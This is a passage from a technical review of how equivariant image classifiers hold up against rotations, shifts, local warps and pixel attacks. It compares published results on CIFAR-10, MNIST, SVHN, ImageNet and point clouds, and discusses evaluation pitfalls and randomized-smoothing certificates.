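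Attacks on pixel values rely on gradients because no grid can cover thousands of independent values. A rotation with a shift has only three parameters, so a grid search is practical. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, it requires 7.75 million predictions. If the network is exactly invariant to quarter turns, a test over the full circle needs only the angles from −45° to 45°.

In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) repeated some of their tests with 7,500 versions of each image instead of 775 to see how many failures a grid misses between its points. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by a further 1.3 to 2.5 points. The coarser grid is good enough to compare networks that differ by ten points, but not by two.

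A network may react to the black corners rather than to the rotation, so tests also need to control for padding. The simplest precaution is to use the same padding in training and testing. Another is to add a black border so that the whole image stays in view. On CIFAR-10, this raised the augmented network's accuracy on the full grid from 58.92% to 63.64%. Dumont and colleagues transformed ImageNet images at 256 × 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224 × 224, which fills most of the corners with real content. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tiled copies of the image into a mosaic, transformed the mosaic and cut out the centre.

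The choice of baseline matters even more. On CIFAR-10, augmentation alone raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 2.80% to 58.92%, so beating only the unaugmented baseline is weak evidence for an equivariant network. A stronger baseline tries ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as standard training. It reached 69.17% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid and 52.76% on ImageNet, where augmentation had hardly helped.

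Engstrom and colleagues then added a majority vote over random small transformations of the test image, which raised the best results to 82% and 56%. This vote resembles randomized smoothing but gives no certificate. It can also reduce accuracy, as it did on the standard MNIST network, where grid accuracy fell from 26.02% to 18.80%. Training against pixel noise does not replace these measures, since a CIFAR-10 network trained that way kept only 6.02% accuracy.

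### Three equivariant designs on three datasets

Dumont and colleagues tested three designs. Their G-CNN is equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. Harmonic Networks (H-Nets) use steerable filters designed for arbitrary angles. Oriented Response Networks (ORNs) rotate their filters during the convolution.

Each design had an ordinary counterpart of the same size. On MNIST all the networks had seven convolutional layers and about 34,000 weights, and on CIFAR-10 both had 44 layers and 2.6 million weights. The ImageNet pair had 18 layers and a reported 1.4 million weights each. The attacks rotated images by up to 10° in steps of one degree and shifted them by up to 3 pixels along each axis. The table shows attack success rates (%), so lower is better. The last row is for stAdv, an attack that bends the image locally.

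| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, H-Net | MNIST, G-CNN | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, G-CNN | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, ORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 77.9 | 52.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Shift | 2.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 88.8 | 66.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Rotation and shift | 6.2 | 20.5 | 3.4 | 88.4 | 70.1 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Local warp (stAdv) | 92.6 | 77.7 | 80.1 | 83.4 | 83.1 | not tested | not tested |

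The G-CNN resisted rotations and shifts better than the ordinary network on both datasets where it was tested. The H-Net did worse, although it is the only one of the three built for arbitrary angles. Rotations fooled it four times as often as they fooled the ordinary network, and shifts nearly seven times as often. Equivariance in the continuous plane evidently did not hold for small digits on a pixel grid. On ImageNet, the ORN resisted rotations slightly better than the ordinary network and shifts slightly worse.

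These success rates are averages over attacks. For each image that the network classifies correctly when unaltered, Dumont and colleagues computed the share of transformations that made the network misclassify it, then averaged these shares. The ORN's 5.7% could mean that 5.7% of these images fail under every transformation and the rest under none, which would give a worst-case accuracy of 94.3% on them, or that every image fails under about one transformation in eighteen, which would give zero. An average can also fall when the attacker gets more options. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, rotation with shift succeeded less often than shift alone (88.4% against 88.8%). A worst-case success rate could not fall this way, because the attacker could still choose a rotation of 0°.

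The CIFAR-10 figures are also surprisingly high, with a shift of at most three pixels reportedly fooling the ordinary network almost nine times out of ten. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network without the usual random crops, and it still classified 81.95% of images correctly after a random shift of up to three pixels.

Two further observations by Dumont and colleagues may explain the discrepancy. On every bird image, more than 80% of the combined attacks failed, and attack success hardly depended on the angle (a correlation of 0.07, against 0.33 for the G-CNN). They conclude that the network had learned nearly invariant features for birds. But a network that labelled almost any resampled picture "bird" would show the same pattern and fail on about nine-tenths of the images. A mismatch in how the test prepared the transformed pictures might cause this. If so, the fall from 77.9%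 to 52.1% for rotations is weak evidence of how the network handles tilted objects. The smaller differences on MNIST and ImageNet are more believable, though they too are averages.

### Local warps

The stAdv attack, from *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), moves each pixel by its own small displacement instead of moving the whole picture at once. The list of displacements is called a flow field. The new value at (u, v) is the original brightness at (u + Δu, v + Δv), read off by bilinear interpolation, where Δu and Δv differ from pixel to pixel. Because the result varies smoothly with the displacements, apart from kinks at the grid lines, the attacker can follow gradients to a flow field that minimizes

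L_adv + τ · L_flow.

The first term is small when the network gives the wrong label that the attacker wants. The second is small when neighbouring pixels move together, and the weight τ sets the balance between the two terms. A 32 × 32 image has 2,048 displacement values, far too many for a grid search. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a study in which people judged such warped images to be closer to the originals than images altered by standard pixel attacks.

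Dumont and colleagues set τ to 0.10 and attacked each image once for every wrong label. They hoped that equivariant networks would resist the attacks, since a small patch of a warped image looks roughly like a rotated patch of the original. On MNIST, the attack success rate fell from 92.6% to 80.1% for the G-CNN and 77.7% for the H-Net. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at about 83%. Neighbouring patches turn by different amounts under a warp, so no symmetry of the whole image relates the warped image to the original.

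No certified rate corresponds to the attack's 83% success rate, because the penalty discourages large warps without capping them, and so the attack does not draw on a fixed set of images. Certifying a network against warps would first require a stated limit on the flow field.

### Special architecture or better training

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml ran the comparison that Dumont and colleagues had not. They tested rotations within ±30° and shifts within ±3 pixels, using the 775-point grid, and scored the worst case for each image. Their datasets were CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street.

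The tests included a 44-layer G-CNN equivariant to quarter turns and reflections, and two networks designed to straighten the image before classifying it. A Spatial Transformer Network (STN) learns from data which correction to apply. An Equivariant Transformer Network (ETN) converts the image to coordinates in which a rotation, for example, becomes a shift.

Their alternative was an ordinary 32-layer network with an extra penalty in training. For each training image x with label y, the program generates a transformed copy x′ and minimizes

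loss + λ · D(f(x′), f(x)),

where D measures how much the two predictions differ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is the usual classification loss, computed on either x or x′. The copy can be a random one or the worst of ten. The results below (in %) use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, as D. Each accuracy is a mean over five training runs.

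| Network | Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 92.11 | 9.52 | 95.48 | 18.85 |
| G-CNN | standard | 93.39 | 16.85 | 96.07 | 25.12 |
| ETN | standard | – | – | 95.53 | 13.15 |
| STN | standard | – | – | 95.61 | 36.68 |
| Ordinary | random rotations | 89.93 | 58.29 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| G-CNN | random rotations | 93.08 | 71.64 | 95.05 | 84.90 |
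| ETN | random rotations | – | – | 95.57 | 84.21 |
| STN | random rotations | – | – | 95.55 | 79.28 |
| Ordinary | random copy and penalty | 89.33 | 73.50 | 96.16 | 90.69 |
| Ordinary | worst of ten, no penalty | 91.76 | 71.17 | 96.03 | 90.35 |
| Ordinary | worst of ten and penalty | 90.41 | 77.47 | 96.13 | 92.71 |

On CIFAR-10, the G-CNN architecture alone raised grid accuracy by 7 points, while random rotations in training raised it by 49. With rotations in the training data, the G-CNN beat the ordinary network by 13 points, but the penalty gave the ordinary network a slightly larger gain, even with one random copy per image. On SVHN, the ordinary network with the penalty beat all three special architectures by at least 5 points. The ETN with standard training did worse on the grid than the ordinary network.

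Some details of the comparison favour the penalty. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml chose λ using grid accuracy on the test set, although they found that a wide range of values worked well. They also never trained the G-CNN with the penalty, and name that combination as future work. One detail favours the G-CNN, which had 12 more layers than the ordinary network. The experiment supports the claim that training can match these architectures against small rotations and shifts, but it does not show whether an equivariant network would also benefit from the same training.

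Theory also supports the penalty. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml prove that if the label is the same for every version of an image in the permitted range, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss is invariant over that range and also has the lowest ordinary loss. Under these conditions, robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. Clean accuracy rose from 95.48% to 96.13% on SVHN, which fits this prediction, but fell from 92.11% to 90.41% on CIFAR-10. House numbers naturally appear at many slants, so training on tilted digits helps on the ordinary test set, whereas most CIFAR-10 objects are upright.

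A side experiment shows how easily a tester can overstate robustness. The team trained one network to estimate the rotation and shift, and a second to classify the straightened image. On CIFAR-10 this pair reached 83.05% on the grid, better than anything in the table. But the program got this result by subtracting the estimated transformation from the true one and applying only the remainder to the original image, which a deployed system wouldn't have. When the program instead straightened the transformed image, which added a second round of interpolation and padding, accuracy dropped to 44.88%.

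### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Augmentation was also hard to beat in a recent test on photographs. Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, classified moths photographed from above, using test images they had rotated through the full circle, shrunk and sheared. An ordinary vision transformer trained with augmentation averaged 95.1% on European moths and 70.7% on Ecuadorian ones. Adding a module that estimates the correction in polar coordinates, where a rotation becomes a shift, lowered these to 94.7% and 67.6%. Their own straightening module, which has no built-in equivariance, did best, with 96.5% and 72.5%. These are average accuracies, so worst-case accuracy would be lower.

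Making a network invariant to one kind of transformation does not make it invariant to others. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 20° and tested VGG-16 networks that they had modified to be more stable under shifts. Every version lost accuracy steadily as the angle grew. The unmodified network stayed above 62% at 20°, while the version most stable under shifts had the lowest accuracy. Averaging over positions removes information about where a feature lies, but each filter still responds to only one orientation.

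Rotating a point cloud, unlike rotating an image, involves no grid. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, tested ten networks on five collections of scanned or computer-generated objects. Three describe each point relative to local axes that turn with the object. Two others, called Vector Neurons, replace each number inside the network with a three-dimensional vector that rotates with the input.

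The team turned the objects by 20° to 120° about one axis at a time and compared the network's internal summary of each object before and after. Their main measure, drift, is how much the similarity between the two summaries falls as the rotation increases from 80° to 120°. On the ModelNet40 collection, with rotation about the vertical axis, drift was at most 0.0003 in absolute value for RIConv, one of the three networks with local axes, and between 0.024 and 0.259 for the ordinary networks. For both Vector Neuron networks, it stayed below 0.0001 in every rotation test.

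Drift alone is a weak measure, since a network that had already lost all similarity at 80° would also show no drift. But RIConv and the Vector Neurons responded equally at all five angles, as their construction implies. The tests average over objects and do not search for the worst rotation of each one. This doesn't matter for an exactly invariant network, because the proof of invariance also covers the angles between those tested.

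Training can bring ordinary point-cloud networks close to the accuracy of rotation-invariant ones. When Chowdhury and colleagues widened the range of rotations in the training data, the ordinary networks lost only a little accuracy, about the same at every angle. They also trained all ten networks with a penalty for producing different summaries of an object and its rotated, noisy or partly hidden versions. On an independent set of rotated objects, the best rotation-invariant network then reached 90.0% accuracy and the best ordinary one 88.5%.

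Exact invariance often came with sensitivity to noise in these tests. In four of the five collections, the three networks with local axes were among the most sensitive to random displacement of the points, probably because the noise also moves the axes. The Vector Neurons were similarly sensitive.

### What the tests say about the angles in between

For photographs, exact equivariance at four angles contributes little at other angles. The G-CNN of Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, trained without rotated images, kept 16.85% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid. The architecture became valuable once the training data included those other angles, which suggests that the network learned most of its robustness there from examples. However, the 16.85% figure does not separate the effects of rotations and shifts, and neither Dumont and colleagues nor Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml report a per-image worst case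 for a G-CNN under rotation alone.

A worst-case test also gives an upper bound on the share of images that any method could certify. For rotations within ±30° and shifts within ±3 pixels, that bound is 16.85% of the test images for the first G-CNN and 71.64% for the one trained on rotations. The true limits are probably a few points lower, because a finer grid usually finds more failures. Certifying the images that pass the test requires a method that covers whole ranges of angles, even for equivariant networks.

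## Testing equivariant networks with pixel attacks

A pixel attack leaves the content of an image in place and adds a small number to each pixel value. Built-in symmetry is designed to handle geometric changes, but it also restricts what a network can learn, which could make pixel attacks easier or harder. Some published studies found no benefit or even harm, while one from 2025 reported a benefit almost as large as that of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images.

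Most of these studies used attacks that follow the gradient of the network's loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)),

which moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss L. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point within the permitted distance and takes many smaller steps. After each step it pulls the image back within the limit. PGD is normally the stronger attack because the direction that raises the loss changes along the way.

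Exact quarter-turn invariance makes a network equally sensitive to pixel changes at all four orientations. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Can we have it all?* that the highest fooling rate an attacker can reach is the same on the original and the transformed test images. That rate could be 5% or 100%, so only experiments can show whether symmetry helps against pixel attacks.

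### A test that could not show a difference

Dumont and colleagues attacked their rotation-equivariant networks with FGSM and DeepFool as well as with rotations. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it, repeating this until the label changes. The two attacks completely fooled the classifiers in almost all cases, and Dumont and colleagues concluded that equivariance adds no significant robustness against these attacks.

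The paper reports this result in a single sentence, without the size of the changes. DeepFool in its usual form doesn't limit the size of the change, so it fools almost any network, and the informative measure is how far it had to move the image. FGSM also fools most undefended networks once ε is large enough. The result shows that equivariant networks are not immune, but it doesn't show whether they are harder to fool than ordinary ones, since they could have needed changes twice as large.

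### How shift invariance can shrink the margin

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, argue that making a classifier invariant to shifts can make it easier to fool with small pixel changes. Their theory starts with a linear classifier, which computes the score w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ from the d pixel values and compares it with a threshold. When the weights w are scaled to length 1, the margin is the gap between the lowest score in one class and the highest in the other, and an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of about half the margin to fool the classifier.

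Suppose one class contains a single image of a white dot on grey, and the other a single image of a black dot in the same place. Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1. The best classifier puts all its weight on the dot's pixel, so the scores are 1 and −1 and the margin is 2. To fool it, an attacker must make an ℓ2 change of 1, which erases the dot.

Shift invariance requires the same answer wherever the dot appears, with shifts wrapping around the edges of the image. The white dot's scores at its d possible positions are the weights w₁, …, w_d, and the black dot's scores are −w₁, …, −w_d, so the margin between the classes is twice the smallest weight. Since the squared weights add up to 1, the smallest weight is at most 1/√d, which happens when all the weights are equal. The largest possible margin therefore falls from 2 to 2/√d, and the score then depends only on the mean brightness of the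 image.

For a 28 × 28 image, √d is 28, so an ℓ2 change of 1/28, or about 0.036, reaches the boundary. The attacker makes this change by subtracting 1/784, about 0.0013, from every pixel, and the white dot remains clearly visible. For a 224 × 224 image, the distance is only about 0.0045.

For arbitrary images, Singla and colleagues compare average scores. Write xˢ for the image x shifted by s positions, and let m(x) = (1/√d) Σ xᵢ, which is the mean brightness multiplied by √d. Averaged over all shifts, the score w·xˢ equals m(w) · m(x). The gap between the shifted copies of x and those of an image z from the other class cannot exceed the difference between their average scores,

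m(w) · (m(x) − m(z)).

Since w has length 1, m(w) is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when all the weights are equal. The margin is therefore at most m(x) − m(z). If the two images have the same mean brightness, no linear classifier can separate all their shifted copies.

In the dot example, quarter turns alone reduce the margin far less than shifts do. A dot away from the centre has four positions under quarter turns, so the smallest of the four weights can be at most 1/2 and the margin falls from 2 to 1, whatever the size of the image. A G-CNN combines quarter turns with shifts, but the shifts already move the dot to every position, so adding the turns doesn't reduce the margin further. If the argument carries over to real networks, the harm comes mainly from shift symmetry, which ordinary convolutional networks largely share.

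A nonlinear classifier can be shift-invariant without having a small margin. For example, the score "brightest pixel value plus darkest pixel value" is exactly invariant to shifts and equals 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one. The smallest change that brings the white dot's score to zero lowers the dot to 1/2 and some other pixel to −1/2, which is an ℓ2 change of about 0.71 at any image size.

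Robustness depends on which classifier training finds. Singla and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide, two-layer convolutional network that averages over all positions learns the mean-brightness boundary when trained on one image and its negative. The fully connected counterpart, which has separate weights for every pixel, keeps a constant margin. Networks of ordinary size behaved the same way on the dot images. An attack needed an average ℓ2 change of nearly 1 to fool the fully connected network, but only about 1/√d to fool the convolutional one.

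### Shift invariance on real data

Singla and colleagues compared fully connected networks with convolutional networks that were exactly invariant to wrap-around shifts, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The two kinds of network had similar accuracy on clean images, but the fully connected networks kept more of their accuracy under PGD attacks with either an ℓ2 or an ℓ∞ limit, especially against larger changes.

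These networks differ in more than their symmetry, so another experiment on MNIST varied shift invariance within one design. Each network had a single layer of 1,000 filters as large as the whole 28 × 28 image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Wrap-around padding adds positions and makes the network more invariant. The network kept its prediction under a random shift 18% of the time without padding and 98% of the time with 28 pixels of padding. The more invariant networks were less robust to PGD. This is the best evidence on real images that shift invariance reduces robustness, although padding also changes how many positions feed the final layers.

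The comparisons between larger networks are harder to interpret because the networks differ in many ways besides shift invariance. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, kept its prediction under shifts 35% of the time, a sparse fully connected network 29%, and the residual networks more than 75%. AlexNet and the fully connected network had lower clean accuracy than the residual networks but lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew. On ImageNet, vision transformers were less consistent under shifts and more robust than the residual networks tested. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a firm theoretical basis for ranking these networks by shift invariance.

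Their PGD attack was also fairly weak, with ten steps and one random start. A weak attack undermines a claim of robustness more than a finding of harm. A stronger attack could lower every network's accuracy, but it would reverse the ranking only if it lowered the fully connected networks' accuracy much more than the others'.

Shift invariance increased robustness in one of the synthetic tests. Each signal had 2,000 values, and the table shows the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each network.

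| Signals and network | 50 signals per class | 100 signals per class | 200 signals per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The shifted copies of one random signal point in up to 2,000 independent directions, which makes it hard to keep two classes far apart. A shifted sine wave is still a combination of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so its shifted copies span only two directions. In a third dataset, Singla and colleagues controlled the distance between the classes separately and found that this distance predicted robustness better than the number of directions did. A symmetry seems to reduce robustness when it brings the transformed copies of different classes close together,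 which depends on the data.

### Training for rotations and training for pixel noise

Kamath and colleagues studied how training that improves robustness to rotations affects robustness to pixel changes. They trained networks on random rotations within ranges from 0° up to ±180° and attacked them with PGD. Wider ranges made predictions more stable under random rotations but less stable under PGD. Conversely, adversarial training with larger pixel changes made predictions less stable under rotation. These trends held across MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

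The networks included G-CNN versions of several standard designs, but equivariant layers do not guarantee an invariant prediction. According to the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, the MNIST G-CNN has four layers equivariant to quarter turns that feed two dense layers, with no pooling over orientations in between, so a quarter turn can change the prediction. Experiments on this network therefore measure the effect of rotation training on an equivariant design rather than the effect of exact invariance.

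Exact invariance would also rule out part of the trade-off. Kamath and colleagues measured how adversarial training affects rotation robustness in ordinary networks, which can lose what they have learned about rotations. Adversarial training cannot weaken a network's exact quarter-turn invariance, because the proof of invariance holds for any weights, but it could still affect robustness at the angles in between.

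Their theorem supports a narrower claim than the experiments suggest. In its model, one input value x₀ matches the label (1 or −1) with probability p, and d further values each carry a weak, noisy trace of it. A transformation cyclically shifts the weak values and leaves x₀ alone. An attacker who may change each value by 4/√d can reverse all the weak traces, but cannot flip x₀ when d is large. If a classifier has accuracy 1 − η on transformed inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

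1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p.

With p = 0.6, a classifier that is 90% accurate on transformed inputs is at most 40% accurate under attack. The proof extends a known trade-off between accuracy and pixel robustness, and the same bound holds without any transformation. In this model, pixel robustness therefore conflicts with accuracy rather than with invariance. The classifier that returns x₀, for example, is perfectly invariant and immune to the attack but only 60% accurate.

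Loss of accuracy also explains much of one result on CIFAR-10. The supplement reports the figures below (in %) for VGG-16 networks with adversarial training, attacked with changes of up to 8/255. Its column headings appear to be in the wrong order. This report reassigns them on the basis that only PGD accuracy can have a separate value for each attack setting.

| Rotations in training | Clean | Randomly rotated | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 smaller steps |
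|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.60 | 32.51 | 45.05 | 43.27 |
| up to ±180° | 54.29 | 53.92 | 33.11 | 32.71 |

Rotation training lowered accuracy under PGD, the longer attack, by about 11 points, but it lowered clean accuracy by 25. As a share of clean accuracy, PGD accuracy therefore rose from 54% to 60%. Comparing these shares is still not fair, because the images that the weaker network still gets right are probably the easier ones. For the networks without adversarial training, Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by mostly counting unchanged predictions instead of correct ones, and the trade-off remained.

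Training a network for one threat and then the other failed because the network lost the first kind of robustness while acquiring the second. Kamath and colleagues did better by attacking randomly transformed images during training and gradually making both the transformations and the attacks harder. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) likewise found that alternating between threats is critical for balancing the two kinds of robustness. But its best jointly trained network did worse than the specialised ones in every setting except rotation and shift combined with ℓ∞ noise.

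Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, tested whether patterns that help against pixel attacks also help against rotations. They used an altered version of CIFAR-10 in which only patterns robust to PGD indicate the label. Training on these images raised the accuracy of several ordinary networks under PGD. The table shows its effect on their worst-case accuracy (%) over 31 angles within ±30° and over the usual 775-point grid of rotations and shifts.

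| Network | Rotations in training | Rotation, original data | Rotation, altered data | Grid, original data | Grid, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | up to 2° | 36.77 | 24.94 | 15.28 | 9.88 |
| G-CNN | up to 2° | 41.74 | 26.95 | 19.36 | 10.78 |
| STN | up to 2° | 41.01 | 26.40 | 19.94 | 10.09 |
| Ordinary | up to 30° | 58.75 | 42.62 | 35.42 | 24.53 |
| G-CNN | up to 30° | 75.38 | 51.97 | 53.19 | 34.57 |
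| STN | up to 30° | 86.10 | 70.86 | 67.47 | 48.64 |

The altered data lowered robustness to rotation in all six cases. Clean accuracy also dropped by about ten points, which accounts for only part of the loss. The G-CNN trained on rotations lost 23 points under rotation alone, despite its equivariant layers.

The columns for the original data also show a G-CNN's accuracy under rotations without shifts. With hardly any rotation in training, it was 5 points more accurate than the ordinary network, and with rotations of up to 30° it was almost 17 points more accurate. The ordinary network had 50 layers and the G-CNNs had 18 or 34, so greater depth does not explain the advantage.

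### A large reported benefit

Wang and colleagues (2025) report that equivariant layers greatly improve resistance to pixel attacks without adversarial training. In their parallel design, an ordinary layer and a layer equivariant to quarter turns process the same image. One version adds a third branch that resizes the image to several scales, applies the same filters to each, and resizes the results back. The network joins the branches' outputs and passes them to ordinary layers. The cascaded design applies the different kinds of layer in sequence.

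The parallel network with all three branches was the most robust of these designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, under PGD with an ε of 0.01, its accuracy was 29.62%, compared with 2.49% for an ordinary network. Adding only the rotation branch to the ordinary one gave 24.72%, and adding only the scale branch gave 21.34%. With an ε of 0.04, accuracy fell to 6.04% for the three-branch network and below 1% for the ordinary one. The ten-layer cascaded network's accuracy fell to almost zero under the stronger PGD attacks.

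The ranking changed on CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 images corrupted by blur, fog, noise and other effects. Under an attack with an ε of 0.01, the three-branch network's accuracy averaged 2.95%, compared with 7.28% for the ordinary network and 13.59% for the parallel network without the scale branch. If the benefit came from symmetry itself, slightly blurring the images should not remove it.

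The highest figures come from a ten-layer network in which every convolutional layer is equivariant to quarter turns. Wang and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network adversarially trained with PGD. The table shows accuracy (%) under PGD.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 67.0 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 42.1 |
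| Equivariant, standard training | 64.96 | 58.87 | 52.37 | 37.80 |

Adversarial training did better at every limit in the table. The equivariant network did better only under the weaker FGSM attack, for example scoring 60.23% against 57.3% at a limit of 0.05. Still, its 52.37% at 0.03 would be remarkable for a network trained without attacked images. That limit is close to 8/255, where the adversarially trained VGG-16 of Kamath and colleagues scored 43.27%.

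Such a result needs evidence that the attack worked properly. A gradient attack can fail because the network is robust, or because the network's gradients are tiny or misleading, which is called gradient masking. PGD did more damage than FGSM here, so the most obvious sign of masking is absent. But Wang and colleagues do not state how many steps PGD took, and they do not report a gradient-free attack or one adapted to their architectures.

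The baselines may also not be a fair comparison, because the extra branches add features and the study does not report matching the number of weights, a control that Dumont and colleagues used. Its tables of attack results omit accuracy on clean images, so a reader cannot tell whether a network resists attacks better or already classified more images correctly before the attack.

### The theory behind the reported benefit

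Wang and colleagues claim that equivariance yields tighter certified bounds under CLEVER, a method for estimating how large a pixel change a network can withstand. For each other class, CLEVER divides the gap between the top class's score and that class's score by the steepest slope of the gap within a ball around the image. The smallest result is the estimated radius.

With the true L, this calculation gives a valid certificate as long as the radius does not extend beyond the ball. But CLEVER estimates L from gradients at sampled points, and the sample can miss the steepest one. Suppose the gap is 2 and the true L is 10, so the safe radius is 0.2. If the steepest sampled slope is 5, CLEVER returns 0.4, and a harmful change may exist at 0.3. CLEVER therefore gives an estimate, not a certificate. Wang and colleagues report no CLEVER value for any of their networks, and "certified" in their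 paper describes the theoretical framework rather than a measured result.

The theorem on gradients implies equal sensitivity across the four orientations. A fragile network satisfies it as well as a robust one, so the theorem does not imply a larger radius. The last step of the proof also assumes that the slope is steepest at the centre of the ball. Symmetry relates the centres of the four balls to one another but does not limit how the slope varies inside a ball.

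Wang and colleagues also distinguish pixel changes that follow an image's orbit from those that leave it, and prove that the gradient varies little along the orbit. Under quarter turns, the orbit consists of at most four separate images, so every small pixel attack leaves it. They note that equivariant networks remain susceptible to attacks in those directions. Most of their networks also combine equivariant and ordinary layers, so the theory does not fully apply to them.

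### Checks for a claim of pixel robustness

The weaknesses of these studies suggest what a convincing test of an equivariant network would include.

- Run the numerical test of invariance described earlier. If the network passes, adding the turned noise to a turned image must give the same scores as the original attack, which also checks the code.
- State ε on the original brightness scale. Many programs rescale pixel values before the first layer. If that step multiplies them by four, an ε of 0.03 after rescaling is less than 2/255 before it.
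- Run PGD with at least 100 steps and several random starts, then increase both until accuracy stops falling. Going from 10 to 100 steps cost the VGG-16 networks above less than two points.
- Adapt the attack to the architecture. A maximum over orientations passes the gradient only through the winning orientation, so it is worth replacing the maximum with an average while searching and then testing the result on the unchanged network.
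- Try attacks that do not use the network's gradient. One kind changes patches at random and keeps whatever lowers the correct class's score. Another reuses changes that fooled an ordinary network. If either fools images that PGD could not, the PGD accuracy was too high.
- Raise ε to 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can then turn every image into the same plain grey, so no network can truly exceed the share of the most common class, 10% on CIFAR-10. A higher measured accuracy means the attack is failing.
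- Match the number of weights, the training data and, as far as possible, the clean accuracy. Where clean accuracy differs, also report the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack.
- Give both the ordinary and the equivariant network standard and adversarial training, which makes four networks in all. The comparison between the two with adversarial training shows whether symmetry adds anything to the usual defence.

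## Certifying a range of angles by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify every angle in a continuous range, whereas a G-CNN's exact symmetry certifies only isolated angles and attacks can only show which angles fail. Smoothing works with any network because the proof relies only on how often the network gives each answer.

### Randomizing the transformation

The smoothing certificate for pixel noise carries over to any transformation whose parameters add up. Let ψᵦ be a transformation with parameter β, such as a shift by β pixels, and suppose that applying ψᵧ and then ψᵦ always gives the same image as applying ψ with parameter β + γ. The smoothed classifier g draws β many times from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, asks the base classifier f to label ψᵦ(x) each time, and returns the most frequent label. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the top class and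 p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Fischer and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer on ψᵧ(x) for every γ of size up to

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If we take p_B = 1 − p_A, this becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), the radius given earlier for pixel noise. The proof is nearly the same, except that the attacker shifts the parameter instead of the pixel values, so r is in the parameter's units, such as pixels or degrees.

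Shifts by whole pixels with mirror padding satisfy the assumption. Li and colleagues drew random shifts from a Gaussian with σ = 30 pixels, rounded them to whole pixels, and certified 50.0% of their ImageNet test images against shifts of up to 100 pixels in any direction. With σ = 40 pixels, they certified 55.4%. With σ = 20 pixels, they certified none, because the largest shift that can be certified with 100,000 votes is about 3.8σ, or 76 pixels.

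When a point cloud is rotated repeatedly about a fixed axis, the angles also add, so the formula gives a range in degrees. With σ = 20°, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certificate covers rotations of up to 25.6° in either direction.

### Why the formula fails for rotated images

An attacker who rotates an image x by γ submits Rᵧx, where Rᵧ denotes rotation by γ with interpolation. The smoothed classifier rotates this image again by random angles β and votes on the results, RᵦRᵧx, which have been interpolated twice. The proof assumes that it votes on images rotated once by β + γ, but the white-line example showed that rotating twice does not give the same image.

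The difference between interpolating an image once and twice is small, but the theorem doesn't limit how much it can change f's output. For example, a base classifier could label every image interpolated once "truck" and every image interpolated twice "car". The vote on the original image would be unanimous, so the formula would give a wide range, yet almost any rotation by the attacker would change the answer.

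Real networks are less extreme, so the vote is still a useful defence without a guarantee, which Fischer and colleagues call the heuristic version. To attack each image, they tried 100 random angles within ±30° and kept the one with the highest loss. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 26% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 85% for the vote over random rotations. On ImageNet, the vote raised accuracy from 56% to 76%. However, the attack chose angles using the base network's loss, so an attack aimed at the vote itself might lower accuracy further.

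### Distributional and individual guarantees

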